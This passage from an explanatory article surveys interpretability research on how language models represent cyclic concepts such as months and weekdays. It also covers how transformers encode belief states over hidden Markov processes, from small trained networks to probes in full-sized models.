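The first pair traces the circle, and later pairs add ripples. When scores fall off smoothly with distance, a₁ is the largest, so the circle dominates. The months in Wikipedia roughly follow this pattern, and the predicted shapes closely match those in both word embeddings and large language models.

The circle remained even when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words vary with the time of year, and they are enough to place the months in order. For example, "snow" could link December to January even if the two months never appeared near each other.

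Other work extends this explanation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained cyclical structures by compressing records of which words occur together in internet texts. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved that other symmetries in word statistics produce other shapes. Their theory reproduces a sphere on which large language models arrange celestial objects. It is less clear how common such shapes are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and could interpret few beyond the three circles, perhaps because of their method.

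A circle of months therefore shows that the model has learned which months occur in similar contexts, which is different from storing the list as a sequence. The circle has no first item and no instruction to go forward, so something else, such as a successor head, has to supply the direction.

### Seven points or a ring

On a circle drawn through the seven days, the points between days might represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday in Mistral, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to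 its neighbour changed the train departure time the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that distances along such curves match distances between the resulting outputs. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth changes in that work to moving the state near the end of the network, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

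In ordinary web text, hidden states for the same weekday were widely scattered. The team replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting states from each one to remove the effect of the context. After this subtraction, the states formed seven clusters, with almost nothing between them.

This is evidence for discrete items, but the items are single days, each already one token in these models. It does not show that the week is a unit. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept with only seven values is an easy case. Continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

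The team also tested uncertainty, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The hidden state stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a point between the days.

### The same token in different states

Uncertainty of another kind arises when the text does not reveal which stage of a pattern it has reached. Take the endless cycle

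A B A C A B A C …

and suppose a reader joins at a random point. After a lone A, the reader could be at either of the two A positions, with a probability of 1/2 each. After "B A", the position is certain. A belief state is this set of probabilities, as an ideal predictor who knows the cycle would calculate them.

| Text so far | First A | B | Second A | C | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | B or C, equally likely |
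| B A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C |
| C A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

All three texts end in the same token, but a good predictor must be in a different internal state after each. The predictor must also distinguish B from C, even though A follows both, because the difference will matter one token later.

The cycle is a simple hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token with each move. For every token x, a matrix T(x) gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. If the row vector η is the current belief state, the new one after x is

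η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

Before the first token, η is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Only a move from C to the first A, or from B to the second A, can produce an A, so η T(A) is (1/4, 0, 1/4, 0). The entries sum to 1/2, and dividing them by that sum gives (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), as in the table.

A transformer could track the position in this cycle without calculating any probabilities, since the last two tokens always determine it. A better test would use a process in which no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough to determine the position.

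### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on such a process, called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, and each token gives only partial information about the hidden state. A belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. Each new token maps the triangle into part of itself. Repeating this with different tokens produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

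The transformer's hidden states had 64 entries. The team used linear regression to find the map

b ≈ W a + c

where a is the hidden state after the last layer and b is the correct belief state for the same text. When they plotted the mapped hidden states, the fractal appeared, although the transformer had seen only tokens and never the hidden states that produced them. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also held up when the team fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression was not simply drawing the shape it was given.

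In Mess3, the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief state. This is not true of a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Many of its 36 possible belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But recovering these belief states required combining activations from all the layers. The last layer can drop any distinction that does not affect the next-token prediction.

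These transformers handled at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues tested whether a linear map can recover the belief states, but not whether the networks use them.

A belief state records where a process probably is. In the A B A C cycle, all of its probability soon falls on one of four positions, so the belief states could look like a set of discrete items. In Mess3, the belief state keeps moving among many mixtures of the hidden states. Whether the representation looks discrete depends on the data. Even a discrete representation identifies a place in the sequence without containing the sequence itself.

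### How attention computes a belief, and how beliefs divide

The update rule handles tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in a text in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained on a family of simple hidden Markov models. They concluded that the attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the update. By adapting the equations for ideal prediction to what attention can compute, they predicted the attention patterns, the vectors that the heads add and the resulting geometry.

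A model reading natural text has to keep track of many things at once, such as the topic, the grammar of the sentence and the speaker. If a process consists of five independent parts with three hidden states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief state over all of them needs 242 dimensions. Five separate belief states need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such processes learn the ten-dimensional form and give each part its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. After training, even the tokens' input vectors were divided this way. A single token can therefore carry information about several sequences at once, which conflicts with the view of text as one string of chunks placed end to end.

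### Belief states in full-sized language models

The results above all come from small networks trained on artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The team designed 30 of the Markov models for the study, so the language models had probably never encountered them. Linear probes recovered the belief states well, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

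The team then changed the belief-encoding part of the hidden states at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted towards those that fitted the new belief, especially when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, and the intervention may have worked through those alone. The probe results also need caution, because the probes recovered much of the belief state even from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. In the four main examples, Qwen's predictions were about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters.

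These beliefs are about a process the model has just inferred from its prompt. They show that a trained language model can track its place in an unfamiliar pattern, but they are not evidence that its weights store the pattern.

The evidence is weaker for natural text because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search in Gemma 2 9B for groups of directions that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The search found 13 candidates, but only a few were shapes in which the position helped with prediction more than any single direction did. The paper presents this evidence as preliminary.

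Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided the problem by adding a known hidden state to ordinary prose. While Gemma 2 2B wrote the text, he nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated autoencoder directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability or changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text. A probe on this model identified the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities would identify it 76% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

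The experiment also connects belief states with circles. The average hidden states for the eight directions lay in a ring in the correct order, but this was partly an artefact of traces of the previous direction that remained after each change. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main dimensions. A targeted search still found a circle that explained 38% of the differences between the averages, and the correct order fitted better than any of the 2,519 others possible. In a model trained on text where the direction jumped at random, the correct order fitted no better than most. The eight directions had nothing else in common, so the model must have learned their arrangement from the order in which they followed one another.
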